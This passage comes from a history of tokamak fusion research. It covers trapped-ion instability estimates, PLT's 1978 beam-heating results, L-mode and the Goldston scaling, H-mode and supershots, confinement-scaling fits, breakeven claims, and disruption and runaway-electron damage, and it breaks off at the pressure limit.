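Some particles cannot go all the way around the tube. A field line in a tokamak passes from the outer side of the ring, where the field is weak, to the inner side, where it is strong. The stronger field reflects particles that circle fast but move slowly along the line, as in a mirror machine, so they bounce back and forth on the outer side. About halfway out from the centre of a typical tokamak plasma, roughly half the particles are trapped. Drift makes each particle follow slightly different paths out and back, so its orbit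 is banana-shaped and several times wider than the circle it makes around the field line. A collision can then move the particle by the width of the banana, which speeds up ordinary leakage. Kadomtsev noted that this effect was enough to explain the tokamak's losses at high density. It raised the classical loss rate but did not rule out a reactor.

Waves were the greater worry. Most particles escape the interchange instability because they pass through both the strong and weak sides of the ring's magnetic field. Trapped particles stay on the weak side, so a ripple in their density can grow by the same build-up of charge. Untrapped particles cancel only some of that charge. Collisions between nuclei knock particles out of their traps and damp the wave. A hotter plasma has fewer collisions, so a wave that is harmless in a cool tokamak could grow in a hot one.

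Around 1970 Kadomtsev and Oleg Pogutse estimated how much heat the waves would carry. According to their theory, the wave grows at a rate of about ω²/ν, where ω is its frequency and ν the rate at which electrons collide. The frequency is proportional to T/(B·a·λ), with T the temperature, B the field, a the radius of the plasma and λ the width of the ripple. If each ripple carries plasma across its own width in the time it takes to grow, the diffusion coefficient is about λ² times the growth rate, and λ cancels. Since ν is proportional to density divided by T^(3/2), the result is

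D ∝ T^(7/2) / (n·B²·a²)

where n is the density. Doubling the temperature multiplies the loss rate by 11, whereas Bohm diffusion only doubles. The rise from 1 keV to 10 keV multiplies it by about 3,000.

The heating power needed to maintain a given temperature rises even faster, as T^(9/2), because a hotter plasma also has more heat to lose. Doubling the power would then raise the temperature by only about 17 per cent. A larger machine would still help, because in a wider tube the heat has farther to travel to escape and the waves are weaker, but tokamaks designed by the square rule would have been too small.

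This would have been a hidden obstacle like Bohm diffusion, mild in the first machines and severe in a reactor. T-3's nuclei collided too often for the waves to grow freely, so its good results could not show how severe the waves would be in a reactor. TFTR's designers could not settle the question with data from any existing machine.

### What the Princeton Large Torus found

The Princeton Large Torus, or PLT, started in late 1975 and could test the prediction before TFTR was ready. Its plasma ring had a radius of 1.3 metres, and the tube forming the ring had a radius of 40 centimetres, well over twice the radius of T-3's tube. Heated by the current alone, the nuclei in PLT's plasma reached about 1 keV.

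In the summer of 1978 the experimenters fired neutral beams into PLT and heated the nuclei to about 5.5 keV, or some 60 million degrees. They then raised the beam power to 2.4 megawatts and measured 6.5 keV at the lowest density, about 5 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre in the centre. The ion temperature kept rising roughly in proportion to the beam power, whereas the feared formula predicted only a slow rise.

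The test was fair on the most important point, how freely the trapped particles moved. Theorists measure this by comparing the rate of collisions with the rate of bouncing. Over much of PLT's plasma, the nuclei bounced more than ten times for every collision that could knock them out of a trap. This was well within the range where Kadomtsev and Pogutse expected the waves to grow, and close to the conditions in a reactor. The nuclei nevertheless kept their heat. The electrons became about 50 per cent hotter, which is what the experimenters expected if the plasma kept its heat about as well as it had before they turned on the beams.

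The test conditions differed from those in a reactor. PLT's beams heated the nuclei directly and made them much hotter than the electrons, whereas in a reactor the alpha particles heat mainly the electrons, and nuclei and electrons have similar temperatures. Theorists later found that a plasma is less prone to several kinds of turbulence when its nuclei are hotter than its electrons. PLT's density was also low, and its beam power was small compared with what TFTR would need.

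The theorists knew that the estimate had a weak point. They could calculate when a small ripple would begin to grow, but not how large it would become. To get a loss rate, they assumed that the ripple would grow until it had carried plasma across the ripple's own width. Real waves can stop growing much earlier, for example when they disturb one another. Ohkawa and Rostoker's simple argument for Bohm's formula relied on a similar assumption, and stellarator plasmas behaved that way, but for the trapped-ion waves the assumption greatly overstated the loss.

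Princeton had already started building TFTR when the beams went into PLT. If Hirsch had waited for theorists to rule out the trapped-ion instability, he would have delayed the machine by several years over a problem that did not appear in the form they feared. But he was also partly lucky, since in 1972 he had no measurement showing that the theorists were wrong.

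## Confinement that worsened with heating, 1978 to 1997

At the international fusion conference of 1978, Robert Goldston of Princeton presented the high ion temperatures that neutral beams had produced in the PLT tokamak. Kadomtsev, whose theory had predicted that such plasmas would lose heat far faster, congratulated him and called the result very important for future reactors. The good spirit did not last long, according to Wagner (2017) in *The history of research into improved confinement regimes*. Within a few years, experimenters on one tokamak after another found that a plasma held its heat less well as they increased the heating power.

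### Why the plasma current is not enough

Artsimovich had warned that a tokamak's current could not heat its plasma beyond several keV, because the plasma's resistance falls as it gets hotter. By the formula in Shubov (2021), *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors*, the resistivity of a hydrogen plasma falls from nearly twice that of copper at 1 keV to an eighteenth of copper's at 10 keV.

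*Progress Toward a Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (Cordey, Goldston and Parker, 1992) describes reactor designs with currents of 15 to 25 million amperes. In a plasma 2 metres in radius and twice as tall as it is wide, a current of 20 million amperes amounts to about 800,000 amperes per square metre of cross-section. At 10 keV, the current heats each cubic metre with about 660 watts, which is the resistivity times the square of the current per square metre. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and a confinement time of 3 seconds, the same cubic metre loses 160 kilowatts, about 240 times as much.

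More current would help, since the heating rises with the square of the current. But the current would have to be about 15 times larger, and the Kruskal-Shafranov limit would then require a magnetic field about 15 times stronger. Cordey and colleagues say that in practice the current heats the electrons to 2 or 3 keV. They estimate that a steady reactor would need about 100 megawatts of other heating and current drive to bring the plasma from there to ignition.

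By the 1980s experimenters had two ways of supplying that heat, neutral beams and radio waves. The beams, which had worked on PLT, give most of their energy to the nuclei. By January 1992 TFTR had used 30 megawatts of beams, at about 110 keV per atom. To heat with radio waves, experimenters add a little hydrogen or helium to a deuterium plasma and tune the waves to the frequency at which the added nuclei circle the field lines. The wave's electric field then pushes these nuclei at the same point on every turn, and some reach millions of electronvolts. They pass this energy on in collisions, mainly to electrons. This heated JET's electrons to more than 15 keV. Alpha particles in a reactor would also heat mainly the electrons, so in this respect radio waves imitate a reactor better than beams do.

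### Confinement falls as the power rises

Confinement first fell short of expectations before strong heating was introduced. In plasmas heated only by their own current, confinement time rose in proportion to density, a relation called Alcator scaling after the machines at MIT. If this had continued, the triple product would have risen as the square of the density. But when experimenters learned to clean their vessel walls well enough to run at higher densities, they found that confinement time stopped rising and then fell.

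When experimenters heated the plasma with beams or radio waves, the confinement time dropped well below its value with the current alone. Physicists later named this state L-mode, for low confinement, and Wagner describes it as "stubbornly robust and reproducible". He also reports that Rebut, the director of JET, spoke of a "lack of significance of auxiliary heating", meaning heating from outside the plasma.

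At a European conference in Aachen in 1984, Goldston put numbers on the problem. He had collected heating experiments from small and medium-sized tokamaks, with rings 0.9 to 1.6 metres in radius, currents of 100,000 to 600,000 amperes and 0.2 to 6 megawatts of added power. Machines of this class included ASDEX at Garching, PDX at Princeton, Doublet III in San Diego and ISX-B at Oak Ridge. One formula fitted the data:

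τ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ · I · R^1.75 · a^(−0.37) · κ^0.5 · A^0.5 · P^(−0.5)

Here I is the plasma current in amperes, R the radius of the ring and a the radius of the tube in metres, κ the height of the plasma's cross-section divided by its width, A the average mass of the nuclei in units of a hydrogen nucleus, and P the heating power in watts.

The stored heat is the heating power P multiplied by the confinement time. If the confinement time varies as P^(−0.5), the stored heat varies as P^0.5, so doubling the power raises the stored heat by only 41 per cent.

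According to Goldston's formula, more heating power does not bring the triple product any closer to ignition. The triple product is proportional to the stored heat times the confinement time, or P·τ², and τ² varies as 1/P, so the power cancels. Outside heating can still take a plasma from 2 keV to 14 keV, the temperature at which a given pressure yields the most fusion.

Goldston's formula also contradicted the rule, which Post and other planners had used since T-3, that confinement time grows as the square of the tube's radius. In the formula, confinement time depends on the current and the radius of the ring, and it falls only slightly as the tube's radius increases. Wagner calls this size dependence the final surprise, which became clear when physicists compared the large tokamaks of the 1980s with the smaller ones.

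The ITER design that an international team completed in 1990 shows what this meant for a reactor. It had a ring 6 metres in radius, a current of 22 million amperes and a tube 2.15 metres in radius, slightly more than the 2 metres that Post's rule required for ignition. For deuterium and tritium, Goldston's formula gives a triple product of about 1.2 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, but ignition requires 2.9 × 10²¹. To make up the difference with the same shape, field and safety factor, the machine would have to be about 1.6 times larger in every direction, with four times the volume. Wagner writes that confinement of this quality would hardly have allowed an attractive reactor, and Princeton physicists came to call the result the "Goldston Catastrophe".

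Physicists now think confinement worsens with heating because turbulence grows steeply once the temperature falls too quickly from the centre to the edge, so extra heat mostly strengthens the turbulence. This worsening was a hidden obstacle in the sense used here, because plasmas heated only weakly by their own current had not shown it, and the breakeven machines were under construction before anyone had measured it.

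TFTR's builders might have learned of L-mode from PLT in 1978, but the plasmas that reassured them were an exception to it. Wagner classes those plasmas, whose nuclei were much hotter than their electrons, with a special "hot-ion" state that experimenters later learned to produce deliberately. In stellarators, confinement at first did not seem to worsen with heating, and it even improved when experimenters replaced the plasma current with outside heating. In 1986, however, the team on Heliotron-E, a Japanese machine of the stellarator family, reported that confinement there also worsened as heating power rose.

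### The accidental discovery of H-mode

On 4 February 1982 Friedrich Wagner's group was heating plasmas with neutral beams in ASDEX, a tokamak at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Garching. According to EUROfusion's *This discovery made ITER possible* (2022), the plasmas had been uniform until, halfway through the series, their main properties suddenly changed. Many in the control room first suspected impurities and unusually large sawteeth, which are repeated collapses of the temperature at the plasma's centre. In fact the confinement time had doubled and the turbulence at the plasma's edge had almost disappeared, according to ITER's *Fusion history*.

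ITER's *How Fritz Wagner "discovered" the H-Mode* ranks this among the few real discoveries in a field that had mostly advanced by patient work. Nobody had predicted it, and the group had not adjusted the machine to produce a better plasma. Above a certain heating power, the plasma jumped to a new state by itself. Wagner's group published the result that November, and the state became known as H-mode, for high confinement.

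Unlike most tokamaks, ASDEX had coils that shaped the field so that the outermost lines led into a divertor, and no solid surface touched the edge of the confined plasma. Larger divertor tokamaks, including DIII-D in San Diego, soon reproduced H-mode, and so did JET.

Turbulence fixes the ratio between the temperatures at different depths in the plasma, so raising the edge temperature raises the temperature everywhere. A change at the edge can therefore double the heat in the whole plasma. In H-mode, a thin insulating layer forms at the edge and lets the temperature there rise, but the layer also releases bursts of heat that strike the wall.

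Cordey and colleagues found that H-mode confinement times followed Goldston's formula multiplied by about 1.85. The triple product varies as the square of this factor, so H-mode raises it by a factor of 3.4. For the 1990 ITER design, that is an increase from 1.2 × 10²¹ to 4.3 × 10²¹, above the ignition value. The calculation ignores impurities and assumes uniform temperature and density, but it shows why designers adopted H-mode as the normal state of a reactor.

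Confinement still worsened with heating in H-mode. Later fits to H-mode data alone gave an even worse exponent, about −0.69. Stored heat then varies as P^0.31, so doubling the power raises it by only 24 per cent, and doubling the stored heat would take more than nine times the power. If nothing else changes, doubling the power also lowers the triple product by about 23 per cent. The advantage of H-mode is that it confines heat better at the same power, so designers need less heating power to reach a given temperature.

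Experimenters could use H-mode, but at a conference in 1984 Harold Furth said that physicists could not explain it and still understood tokamaks poorly. The Japanese team could not get JT-60 into H-mode, for reasons that were unclear at the time. IFP says the machine had to be rebuilt as JT-60U before it could enter H-mode.

### Supershots

TFTR's operators found another way out of L-mode in 1986, when they cleaned the inside of the vessel with unusual care and discovered afterwards that the confinement time had doubled. IFP calls this an accident. Wagner quotes an account that credits Jim Strachan, who drew on his experience with PLT, so the Princeton group had at least some idea of what was happening.

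Normally, plasma that reaches the wall turns into cold gas and drifts back into the edge. After the team thoroughly cleaned the wall, and later after they fired lithium pellets into the machine, much less gas came back. The density at the edge stayed low while the beams fuelled and heated the centre, so temperature and density both peaked sharply there. The Princeton team called these pulses supershots, and the best had confinement times 3.7 times as long as in L-mode. At the same power and size, that multiplies the triple product by about 14.

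Other laboratories also improved confinement by making the density more peaked. The ISX-B team did this in 1984 by adding a little neon, and confinement improved by a factor of 1.8. But IFP notes that researchers knew which settings gave good results long before they knew why.

It was also unclear whether supershots, which had improved TFTR's results, would work in a larger machine such as a reactor. They depended on a freshly prepared wall, a low density at the edge, and beams that made the nuclei much hotter than the electrons. In a steady reactor, the wall would be in constant use and alpha particles would heat the electrons first.

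### Fitting many machines at once

Because nobody could calculate the turbulent loss, designers depended on formulas like Goldston's. The teams planning ITER pooled data from many tokamaks and fitted two that became standard. ITER89-P, from 1989, describes L-mode. IPB98(y,2), from the ITER physics review of the late 1990s, describes H-mode:

τ = 0.0562 · I^0.93 · B^0.15 · P^(−0.69) · n^0.41 · A^0.19 · R^1.97 · (a/R)^0.58 · κ^0.78

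In this formula, I is in millions of amperes, P in megawatts, the magnetic field B in tesla, and the density n in units of 10¹⁹ per cubic metre.

To fit such a formula, an analyst takes logarithms of both sides. The product turns into a sum:

ln τ = ln C + x·ln I + y·ln R − z·ln P + …

Each plasma pulse in the database gives one value of τ and one value for each quantity on the right side of the formula. The analyst finds the constant C and the exponents that minimize the sum of squared differences between formula and measurement, giving some measurements more weight than others. The fit does not require the exponents to have a physical meaning.

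In *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) tested how many quantities a confinement formula should include. Their preferred version uses only three, plus a factor for the wall material. The exponents compare as follows, with IPB98(y,2) rewritten in terms of the two radii.

| Quantity | Goldston, 1984 | ITER89-P | IPB98(y,2) | Butt and colleagues |
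|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| Radius of ring | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Radius of tube | −0.37 | 0.3 | 0.58 | not used |
| Heating power | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| Height to width | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | not used |
| Density | not used | 0.1 | 0.41 | not used |
| Magnetic field | not used | 0.2 | 0.15 | not used |
| Mass of nuclei | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | not used |

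In every version, confinement improves with current and worsens with heating power. The other exponents vary more, partly because large machines also tend to have large currents and strong heating, which makes the effects hard to separate in the data.

Extrapolating with these formulas has worked at least once. Goldston fitted his to machines with rings up to 1.6 metres in radius. TFTR, JET and JT-60 had rings about 3 metres in radius, currents of up to 7 million amperes and up to 30 megawatts of heating. Cordey and colleagues compared the formula with results from all three. It was off by 4 per cent on average, with a typical scatter of 12 per cent. Goldston was a co-author, but the measurements were made after he had published the formula, so the comparison was a real test. The group concluded that they could predict a reactor's performance with confidence even though they could not explain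 the losses.

Butt and colleagues tested the formulas more strictly. They ordered the machines in the H-mode database by starting date, fitted formulas to the earlier machines and used them to predict the next one. Adding quantities always improves the fit to existing data. A formula with the current alone accounts for 78 per cent of the variation, one with three quantities for 94 per cent and one with nine for 96 per cent. But the error in predicting the next machine was smallest with three quantities and grew when more were added, because the extra terms were partly fitting chance features of the existing machines.

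Small errors in an exponent matter more the further a formula is extrapolated. Butt and colleagues put the uncertainty in the exponent for the ring's radius at about 0.24 in a formula with three quantities. If the next machine has twice the radius, an error of that size alone would change the predicted confinement time by 18 per cent and the triple product by nearly 40 per cent.

Butt and colleagues' predictions for SPARC, the compact American tokamak under construction, depend strongly on the formula. IPB98(y,2) gives a confinement time of 0.77 seconds, the version with three quantities gives 0.68, and one with four gives 0.58. A fit to machines with metal walls alone gives 0.52 seconds, which would halve the triple product. They warn that this last fit may be too pessimistic because it uses few machines of similar size. However, SPARC would have metal walls, unlike most of the machines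 in the older database.

### Planned and achieved Q

TFTR and JET were meant to reach breakeven with a mix of deuterium and tritium. JT-60 was not designed to handle tritium, so its builders aimed for "equivalent breakeven", a deuterium plasma that would reach Q = 1 if half its fuel were tritium.

To calculate an equivalent Q, physicists measure the density, temperature and neutron output of a deuterium pulse, then work out how much fusion power the same plasma would have produced with tritium in it. The calculation assumes that changing the fuel would not otherwise change the plasma. The only tokamaks ever credited with breakeven reached it only in this calculation, not in the fusion power they actually produced.

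| Machine | Planned Q | Best Q with tritium | Best Q extrapolated from deuterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | 1 | 0.27 | not given |
| JET | 1 | 0.64 to 0.67 (1997) | 1.14 (1992) |
| JT-60, rebuilt as JT-60U | 1, equivalent | no tritium used | 1.2 |

The values measured with tritium are lower than the extrapolated ones, even though the experimenters had time to improve their plasmas. JET's team first tried tritium in November 1991, in two of the machine's 16 beam injectors, and produced nearly 2 megawatts of fusion power. In 1997 they produced 16 megawatts from about 24 megawatts of heating. Wurzel and Hsu give a Q of 0.64 for JET's best result, and Butt and colleagues give 0.67. Both figures are less than 60 per cent of the extrapolated value from 1992. Fumento lists JT-60U's breakeven among fusion's false starts because some accounts presented the calculated value as energy the machine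 had produced.

TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts in 1994, then a record, but needed about 40 megawatts of heating. In January 1992, Cordey and colleagues had predicted that both TFTR and JET would reach a Q between 0.5 and 1 and produce more than 10 megawatts when they began full tritium experiments between 1993 and 1995. Both machines exceeded 10 megawatts, but JET reached the predicted Q two years late and TFTR never did.

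Even these results make the machines look a little better than they were. Cordey and colleagues expected most of the fusion power to come from fast beam particles hitting slower nuclei in the plasma, and relatively little from collisions between the plasma's own nuclei. Reactions driven by the beam produce real fusion power, but a reactor near ignition has little or no beam heating and cannot rely on them.

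Performance still improved a great deal. Cordey and colleagues give the best triple product as 1.5 × 10¹⁷ in 1971, 5.5 × 10¹⁸ in 1981 and 9 × 10²⁰ in 1991, a rise of about 160 times in the decade in which physicists discovered L-mode. The confinement time of strongly heated plasmas rose from 0.02 to 1.4 seconds. Larger machines, H-mode and supershots together more than compensated for the degradation, but not by enough to reach breakeven. Hirsch had hoped to reach it by the early 1980s, and no tokamak had done so with deuterium-tritium fuel when TFTR shut down in 1997.

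### The demonstration plant of 2000

In 1976 American planners drew up several programmes that would lead to a demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on how much money Congress provided. US Congress' *Public Law 96-386* (1980), the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, called for an engineering test device by 1990, proof of engineering feasibility by the early 1990s and a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century".

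In his statement on signing the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Carter (1980) called the experimental results "highly encouraging" and spoke of considerable confidence that controlled fusion was achievable. That was fair in October 1980, two years after PLT reached high temperatures and more than three years before Goldston's talk in Aachen. The Department of Energy had been more cautious and had opposed Representative Mike McCormack's earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

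The fusion programme never received the money that the Act authorised. IFP attributes this to the Reagan administration's view that government should pay for basic research and leave new reactors to industry, and to the price of oil, which fell by almost 70 per cent in real terms between 1981 and 1986. Two members of the House asked the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, how far the department had carried out the Act. American fusion spending peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. That year Congress cut the budget for fiscal 1985 and told the department to write a new plan. The head of the American magnetic fusion programme presented a first draft in October, according to the *Summary of the Fusion Power Associates' Symposium*.

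Goldston's formula came out in the same year as these cuts, but IFP attributes the cuts to political and economic causes. Poor confinement may have made fusion harder to defend, but it did not start the decline.

In 1985 Robert Hirsch, who had launched TFTR, turned against the tokamak. He said it was probably impractical as a reactor, and that years of research had not dealt with the "fatal flaws" of its complicated geometry. His complaint, unlike Goldston's, would have stood even if physicists had solved the confinement problem, because engineers would still have had to build and maintain a machine with a ring of plasma inside a ring of interlocking magnets.

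Hirsch kept up the criticism for thirty years. Fusion Power Associates' *Hirsch Critiques US Fusion Program* (2002) reports a talk he gave that year to a National Academies committee, in which he argued that the shape of the machine, and the thick shielding that superconducting magnets need against neutrons, would make tokamak plants too large and expensive to compete with fission. Georgia Tech's *Bob Hirsh's Attack of the Tokamak* (2015) dismisses his later statements as a "series of diatribes" against the most successful concept in the world programme. The tokamak's supporters measured success by the triple product, which was higher in tokamaks than in any other magnetic machine, while Hirsch was asking whether an electricity company would ever buy one.

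But poor confinement raises the cost of a reactor, because a plasma that holds its heat poorly has to be larger. Cordey and colleagues thought the H-mode results were good enough for a reactor with a ring 6 to 7 metres in radius. This is the size range of ITER, which grew out of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. Cordey and colleagues expected construction to begin in about 1996, the first plasma in about 2005 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in about 2008, followed by a demonstration plant.

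The closest match to ITER in the 1980 Act is the engineering device due by 1990. Measured by ITER's expected first plasma, that goal slipped 15 years over a 12-year period. The demonstration plant no longer had a date. If its designers waited for ITER's results, it could not come before the late 2010s, because an experiment starting in 2008 would need several years to produce them and the plant would take years to build.

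## Disruptions and wall damage in larger tokamaks, 1963 to 2026

Designers responded to poor confinement by planning larger tokamaks with larger currents. In such machines, disruptions become a threat to the vessel. A disruption is a sudden loss of confinement that dumps the plasma's heat and current into the machine within milliseconds. Soviet physicists had known about disruptions since the early 1960s.

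### A nuisance in a small machine

In 1962, Ksenia Razumova and her colleagues in Moscow became the first to observe a disruption in a tokamak. In the small machines of the time, a disruption did little more than end the pulse.

T-3's plasma held little energy that could do damage. With a density of 2 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre, electrons at 1 keV and ions at about 0.4 keV, it held at most 3,000 joules, about enough to boil away a gram of water. Its surface was about 6 square metres, so a disruption released some 500 joules per square metre.

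In the summer of 1969, the Moscow physicists Mirnov and Semenov steadily raised the current in T-3A, a rebuilt T-3, lowering the safety factor at the plasma's edge. Helical ripples appeared with four crests around the tube, then three, then two, with quiet periods between them. The major disruptions began with the two-crest ripple.

### The steps of a disruption

A disruption usually starts when something cools the edge of the plasma, such as too much gas or too many impurities. The cooler edge conducts poorly, so the current concentrates in the middle. This steeper current profile drives tearing modes, especially where the safety factor q equals 2. The magnetic islands formed by these modes grow until they overlap, and field lines that used to stay at one depth wander from the centre to the wall.

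Heat runs out along these lines, a stage physicists call the thermal quench. *Disruptions*, a review for ITER's designers by Granetz, Gruber and colleagues, estimates that this stage takes about a tenth of a millisecond in medium-sized tokamaks and would take about one millisecond in ITER.

The cold plasma then has a much higher electrical resistance. If the temperature falls from 10 keV to 10 electronvolts, the resistance rises about 30,000 times, and the current collapses in what physicists call the current quench. This lasts around 5 milliseconds in medium-sized machines and at least 36 in ITER. The falling current induces a voltage that opposes the drop. *The Impact of Collisionality on the Runaway Electron Avalanche* (2024) also describes how lost heat raises the resistance, which causes a spike in the electric field. For ITER, Granetz and colleagues estimate a field of 38 volts per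 metre, or about 1,500 volts around the ring.

The collapse also pushes on the vessel. The changing magnetic field induces eddy currents in the metal, and the main field exerts a force on them. Modern plasmas are taller than they are wide and need active control to stay at the right height. During a disruption the control usually fails, and the plasma drifts up or down into the wall. Part of its current, called the halo current, then flows through the wall and back into the plasma. In JET the halo current has reached 45 per cent of the plasma current.

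The magnetic pressure on the vessel from the plasma's own field would be about 4.5 atmospheres in ITER, compared with 1.4 in JET. Granetz and colleagues concluded that engineers could build to withstand these forces. But the current must collapse neither too fast nor too slowly, because a fast collapse strengthens the eddy currents and a slow one gives the halo current more time to act. Votta, Artola and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models*, give the acceptable collapse time for ITER as 50 to 150 milliseconds.

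### Stored heat grows faster than the wall

A plasma's stored heat is proportional to its pressure times its volume. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its volume by eight and its surface area by four, so at the same pressure there is twice as much heat per square metre of surface. Larger machines usually have higher pressure too.

ITER has 2.1 times as much volume per square metre of plasma surface as JET and three times as much heat in each cubic metre, so it has about six times as much heat per square metre. The increase is larger for the divertor, because its target area grows more slowly than the rest of the machine.

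Damage also depends on how quickly the heat arrives. Heat soaks into a solid to a depth that grows as the square root of time, so the rise in surface temperature is proportional to the energy per square metre divided by the square root of the duration. Carbon or tungsten starts to vaporise or melt when that ratio reaches about 40 to 60 MJ/(m²·√s). Granetz and colleagues compared JET with ITER and with an earlier ITER design that had a larger current. The heat per square metre in the table is their stored heat divided by their surface area.

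| | JET | ITER | Earlier ITER design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current (million amperes) | 4 | 15 | 21 |
| Stored heat (MJ) | 12 | 353 | 1,070 |
| Plasma surface (m²) | 145 | 683 | 1,200 |
| Heat per m² of surface (MJ) | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Load on divertor, MJ/(m²·√s) | 60 | 530 | 1,040 |
| Runaway multiplication | 2 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²² |

JET is at the threshold for damage and ITER is about ten times above it. Granetz and colleagues expected one disruption to melt or vaporise a layer no more than about a tenth of a millimetre thick, so the danger to the divertor comes from repeated disruptions. With the carbon targets ITER's designers then had in mind, a single disruption could also have vaporised up to 4 kilograms of carbon.

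ITER's heat per square metre is about a thousand times T-3's, and its stored heat is more than 100,000 times as large.

### The runaway avalanche

The last row of the table covers runaway electrons, very fast electrons that sceptics had suspected of distorting T-3's temperature measurements. The electric field is far stronger in a disruption, and the electrons reach 10 to 100 MeV.

A runaway electron sometimes hits a slow electron hard enough to make it run away too. Then there are two, and both can do the same again. The rate of multiplication is proportional to the electric field. The field induced by a falling current, added up over the whole collapse, is proportional to the amount of current that disappears. A slower collapse therefore has a weaker field, but the field lasts longer and the electrons multiply about as many times. *Runaway electron avalanche and macroscopic beam formation*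 (2025) gives the total multiplication as

G ≈ exp( I / (I_A · ln Λ) )

where I is the plasma current, I_A is the Alfvén current, about 17,000 amperes, and ln Λ is the Coulomb logarithm, which measures how much distant collisions outweigh close ones. A value of 20 for ln Λ gives an exponent of 2.9 for every million amperes. Granetz and colleagues use a lower coefficient of 2.5, so that

G = exp(2.5 · I), with I in millions of amperes.

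At 3 million amperes the exponent is 7.5, which multiplies the number of runaway electrons by about 1,800. At ITER's 15 million amperes the exponent is 37.5 and the factor is 1.9 × 10¹⁶, about ten trillion times larger.

This changes how many fast electrons it takes to start a dangerous beam. A machine with 3 million amperes needs a starting current of about 830 amperes to turn half its current into runaways, while ITER needs 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ amperes. One electron travelling round ITER's ring at nearly the speed of light carries 1.2 × 10⁻¹² amperes, so around 300 electrons would be enough.

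Other estimates are higher. *Effect of plasma elongation on current dynamics during tokamak disruptions* (2019) takes 50 as a representative exponent for a machine like ITER, and with that exponent a single electron is more than enough. The same paper calculates that a tall plasma reduces the multiplication by a factor of about 26, which is tiny compared with a multiplication of 10¹⁶ or more. The formula holds only while the runaways carry a small part of the current. Once they carry most of it, the electric field weakens and the multiplication stops. Granetz and colleagues expected runaways to carry up to 80 per cent of ITER's current, or 12 million amperes.

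### What runaway electrons did to JET and other machines

*Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (Ratynskaia, Hoelzl et al., 2025) traces the evidence of runaway electron impacts back about fifty years, to the French tokamak TFR. Physicists there were using neutrons to measure the ion temperature and counted too many, because runaway electrons were striking metal and producing gamma rays, which knocked neutrons out of the metal's nuclei. As in ZETA, a few fast particles had produced neutrons that could be mistaken for those from a hot plasma. In 1983, runaway electrons melted the front of a steel antenna with 8-millimetre walls in ASDEX.

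JET has the fullest record. While its wall was carbon, unmitigated disruptions often produced runaway electrons, which appeared in 8 per cent of the nearly 20,000 pulses studied. In experiments with fast disruptions, runaways carried up to 60 or 70 per cent of the original current, about a million amperes, at energies of 10 to 15 MeV. They struck bands of wall less than 10 centimetres wide. Carbon tolerates heat well, so the damage was moderate.

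In 2010 JET switched to a wall of beryllium and tungsten, and accidental runaway electrons almost disappeared. Only two of the 7,000 pulses up to 2014 had any, both while the current was starting up. The metal wall put less radiating material into the plasma, so the current fell more slowly after a disruption. Experimenters had to inject argon to make runaways on purpose.

When they did, the metal was damaged more than carbon had been. An infrared camera recorded a peak of 1,400 °C on the inner wall, above beryllium's melting point of 1,287 °C, and molten beryllium splashed off the tiles. Engineers later removed the tile at the centre of the damage and found hollows 1 to 2 millimetres deep. About 21 per cent of the tile's surface was affected. The experiments suggested that a beam below 150,000 amperes would be unlikely to melt beryllium. ITER has the same limit on runaway current, though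 its wall is tungsten.

Other machines have had more damaging accidents. Runaway electrons caused a water leak in Tore Supra in France, and in WEST, its successor, they made a magnet coil lose its superconductivity. Nearly all of this evidence comes from accidents, because researchers don't want to damage tokamaks on purpose. The first controlled tests came in 2023 and 2024, when DIII-D's team steered runaway beams of about 600,000 amperes into small graphite domes. At the highest doses, above 1,000 joules per square centimetre, the graphite exploded into dust.

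### Edge-localized bursts

H-mode has a milder version of the same heat problem. The insulating layer at the plasma's edge creates very steep pressure and current profiles there, and eventually the edge becomes unstable and loses part of its heat. The layer then rebuilds, and the cycle repeats. Physicists call these bursts edge-localized modes, and Ratynskaia and colleagues identify them, along with disruptions, as the main threats to the wall's lifetime.

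If a burst releases 5 per cent of the stored heat onto the divertor in half a millisecond, JET's divertor receives 0.6 MJ over about 1.6 square metres. That is a load of 17 MJ/(m²·√s), well below the 40 to 60 at which damage begins. ITER's divertor receives 18 MJ over 3.5 square metres, a load of about 225, which melts it. Operators also have to expect bursts in every H-mode pulse, perhaps hundreds in a pulse of several minutes, while disruptions are supposed to be rare.

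The main remedy is coils that add a small ripple to the magnetic field at the edge. The ripple lets a little heat and plasma leak out continuously, so the edge never builds up enough pressure to burst. Todd Evans and his colleagues first suppressed the bursts this way on DIII-D, publishing the result in 2004. Teams on ASDEX Upgrade, on KSTAR in South Korea and on EAST in China have done it since. The method works only at certain values of q and density, and it usually reduces density or confinement somewhat. ITER will have 27 such coils. Its plasma edge will combine a density near the operating limit with very few collisions. Present machines can reach either condition but hardly both together.

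### The limits on current, density and pressure

Operators can also avoid disruptions by staying away from the conditions that cause them. Granetz and colleagues describe a limit on each of three quantities.

The safety factor, q, has to stay above about 2 at the plasma's edge. The Kruskal-Shafranov condition requires only 1, but the two-crest ripple that Mirnov and Semenov saw sets in before q falls that far. ITER is to run at a q of 3. Lowering it to 2 would allow a plasma current of 22.5 million amperes but leave no margin.

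The density limit takes its name from Martin Greenwald of MIT. In units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, it is

n = I / (π·a²)

with the current I in millions of amperes and the radius a of the tube in metres. For ITER, 15/(π × 4) comes to 1.2 × 10²⁰ per cubic metre, and its projected density of 1 × 10²⁰ uses most of that. Fusion power rises as the square of the density, so this is a tight restriction. The limit is a rule fitted to experiments, and Granetz and colleagues thought that it came partly from worsening confinement at high density.

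The pressure limit comes from Francis Troyon's calculations in Switzerland. It restricts beta, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the pressure of the magnetic field, to about

beta (per cent) = 3.5 · I / (a·B)

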